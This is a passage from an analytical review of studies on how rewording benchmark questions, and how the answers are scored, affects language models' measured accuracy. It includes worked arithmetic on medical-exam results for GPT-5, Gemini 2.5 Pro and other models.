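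Lunardi and colleagues have weak evidence that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They found that the number of different answers models gave to a question rose as more wordings were added. But that number can never fall when a wording is added, and faulty paraphrases would also raise it. Models were equally accurate on the first and fifth rewordings, which shows only that neither was harder than the other. Lunardi and colleagues list manual checks as future work.

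### Scoring errors

The way a model's answers are scored can also make the model look sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities it gave the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether its written answers were correct, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so most of the variation had come from the scoring.

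Some of the sensitivity was real, however. Human annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Gemma 2 answered the questions from three of the benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 mini answered those from the other three. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some instructions and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant if the gains and losses cancel out.

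Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions, not the questions, so their results don't directly explain the drops in the two paraphrase studies, which kept the instructions the same. A scoring error that affects both versions equally lowers both scores without creating a gap between them, but it can make the comparison meaningless. In Reddy M and Karmakar's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing and far below the much weaker GPT-4o mini. They interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation. It seems more likely that the scoring failed to extract the answers from the model's long reasoning. If so, the small change in its score on the paraphrases doesn't show how wording affects its accuracy.

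### Tests published in 2026

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used many more rewordings per question, 20 on average. It tested eight open models on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. One language model wrote the rewordings, another checked that the correct answer stayed the same, and a third marked the tested models' answers. The table shows some of the results for GSM8K (the school arithmetic problems) and MMLU.

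| Model | Benchmark | Right in every wording | Right in the original | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 21.4% | 80.6% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 14.2% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the gap between the first and last columns was 74.7 points. This gap does not measure the accuracy lost from an ordinary rewording. If a model answered each wording correctly with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it would get all 21 versions of a question right 0.95²¹ = 34% of the time, even though its average accuracy would be 95%. A model that guessed at random among four options would get at least one of the 21 versions right 99.8% of the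 time.

Across all the rewordings, 67.2% of the questions had at least one flip, but the effect of a single rewording is more informative. One randomly chosen rewording flipped the answers to 30% of these questions, or about 20% of all questions, in one direction or the other. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to zero but didn't repeat identical questions, so it's unclear how many of these flips would have happened without rewording. Even adding blank space made models lose 11.7% of their correct answers.

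Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions did the most harm and reduced the number of correct answers by 48.9%. In the paper's example, the original problem is to find the total thickness of four books, given the thickness of each in millimetres. The reworded version is a series of questions such as how much thinner the third book is than the second, and Phi-4 answered that it didn't have enough information. The published rewording is abridged and contains no measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the full version didn't contain them either.

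No person checked the rewordings or the marking. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to reword the questions and mark the answers, the share of questions that went from right to wrong in at least one wording fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. The ranking of the tested models by sensitivity hardly changed, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because rewording makes far more of their right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Much of this imbalance follows from the models' high original scores, since a model that gets 95% of the original questions right can get worse on 95% of them but improve on only 5%. If the researcher counts a question as lost after a single wrong answer, random changes between identical runs would produce the same imbalance.

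Leading models can also lose accuracy when the change goes beyond a paraphrase. In *Caliper* (2026), replacing the nouns in reasoning questions lowered the scores of nine leading models by an average of 29.6 points on one set and 18.0 on another. But familiar nouns carry information about how things behave, which a model may need to answer a question about cause and effect. These losses therefore don't show what would happen if an examiner only rephrased the question.

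### From affected questions to the total score

A paraphrase test changes every question, so the average loss on the questions equals the loss in the total score. A feature such as "except" appears in only some of them, and its effect on the total is

change in total score = share of affected items × loss on those items

In the Thai medical exam, 24 of 282 questions (8.5%) were negatively worded, and GPT-4's estimated loss on them, from the regression, was about 11 points. That would lower its total score by 0.085 × 11 = 0.9 points. GPT-4 scored 89.0%, so it would have scored about 90% without the loss. With 282 questions, the margin of error is 3.7 points, about four times the effect, so nobody could detect the loss from the total score.

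The formula also shows when a proposed cause is too small to explain a drop in the score. If 8.5% of the questions are negatively worded, accuracy on those questions would have to fall by about 35 points to lower the total score by 3 points. If half of the questions were negatively worded, a fall of 6 points would be enough.

A small change in the total score can still matter to an examinee near the pass mark, or to a company whose model is half a point behind a competitor's. Someone who will often ask negative questions should expect the full 11-point loss on them, so the total is the wrong measure for that person.

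### What near-perfect scores rule out

Recent models have little room for such losses on the Japanese medical exam. In August 2025, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four reasoning models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. Each model was given each question once, in its original wording.

| Model | Right answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
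| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 771 | 97.2% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 764 | 96.3% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 762 | 96.1% | 31 |
| Grok-4 | 758 | 95.6% | 35 |

Even if wording had caused every wrong answer, it would have lowered these models' scores by only 2.8 to 4.4 points. The models also probably did not get their high scores by memorising the wording. The Japanese government published the 2025 exam after the stated end of all four models' training data, and the models still answered 96.0% to 96.5% of its 400 questions correctly. They could therefore handle the wording of almost every question on an exam they had probably never seen.

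But the total can hide a large loss on a rare type of question. The study doesn't report the number of negative questions. If they made up 8.5% of this exam as well, there would be about 67 of them. All 22 of Gemini's errors could in principle be among these, which would put its accuracy on negative questions at 67%. A feature present in half of the questions could have lowered Gemini's accuracy on those questions by at most 5.6 percentage points.

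A moderate effect would be almost impossible to detect at this level of accuracy. If negative wording halved the odds of a right answer, a model's accuracy would fall from 97% to 94% on negative questions. On 67 questions, it would make about four errors instead of two.

The errors suggest that part of the remaining loss came from how the researchers presented the questions. In 31 of the 117 wrong answers, the model chose several options, including the correct one, when the exam allowed only one. The exam states this rule at the start of each section, but the researchers entered most questions in separate chats without additional instructions, so the models may not have seen it. GPT-5 made 12 of its 29 errors this way. If one sentence of instructions had prevented all 12, its score would have been 97.9% instead of 96.3%.
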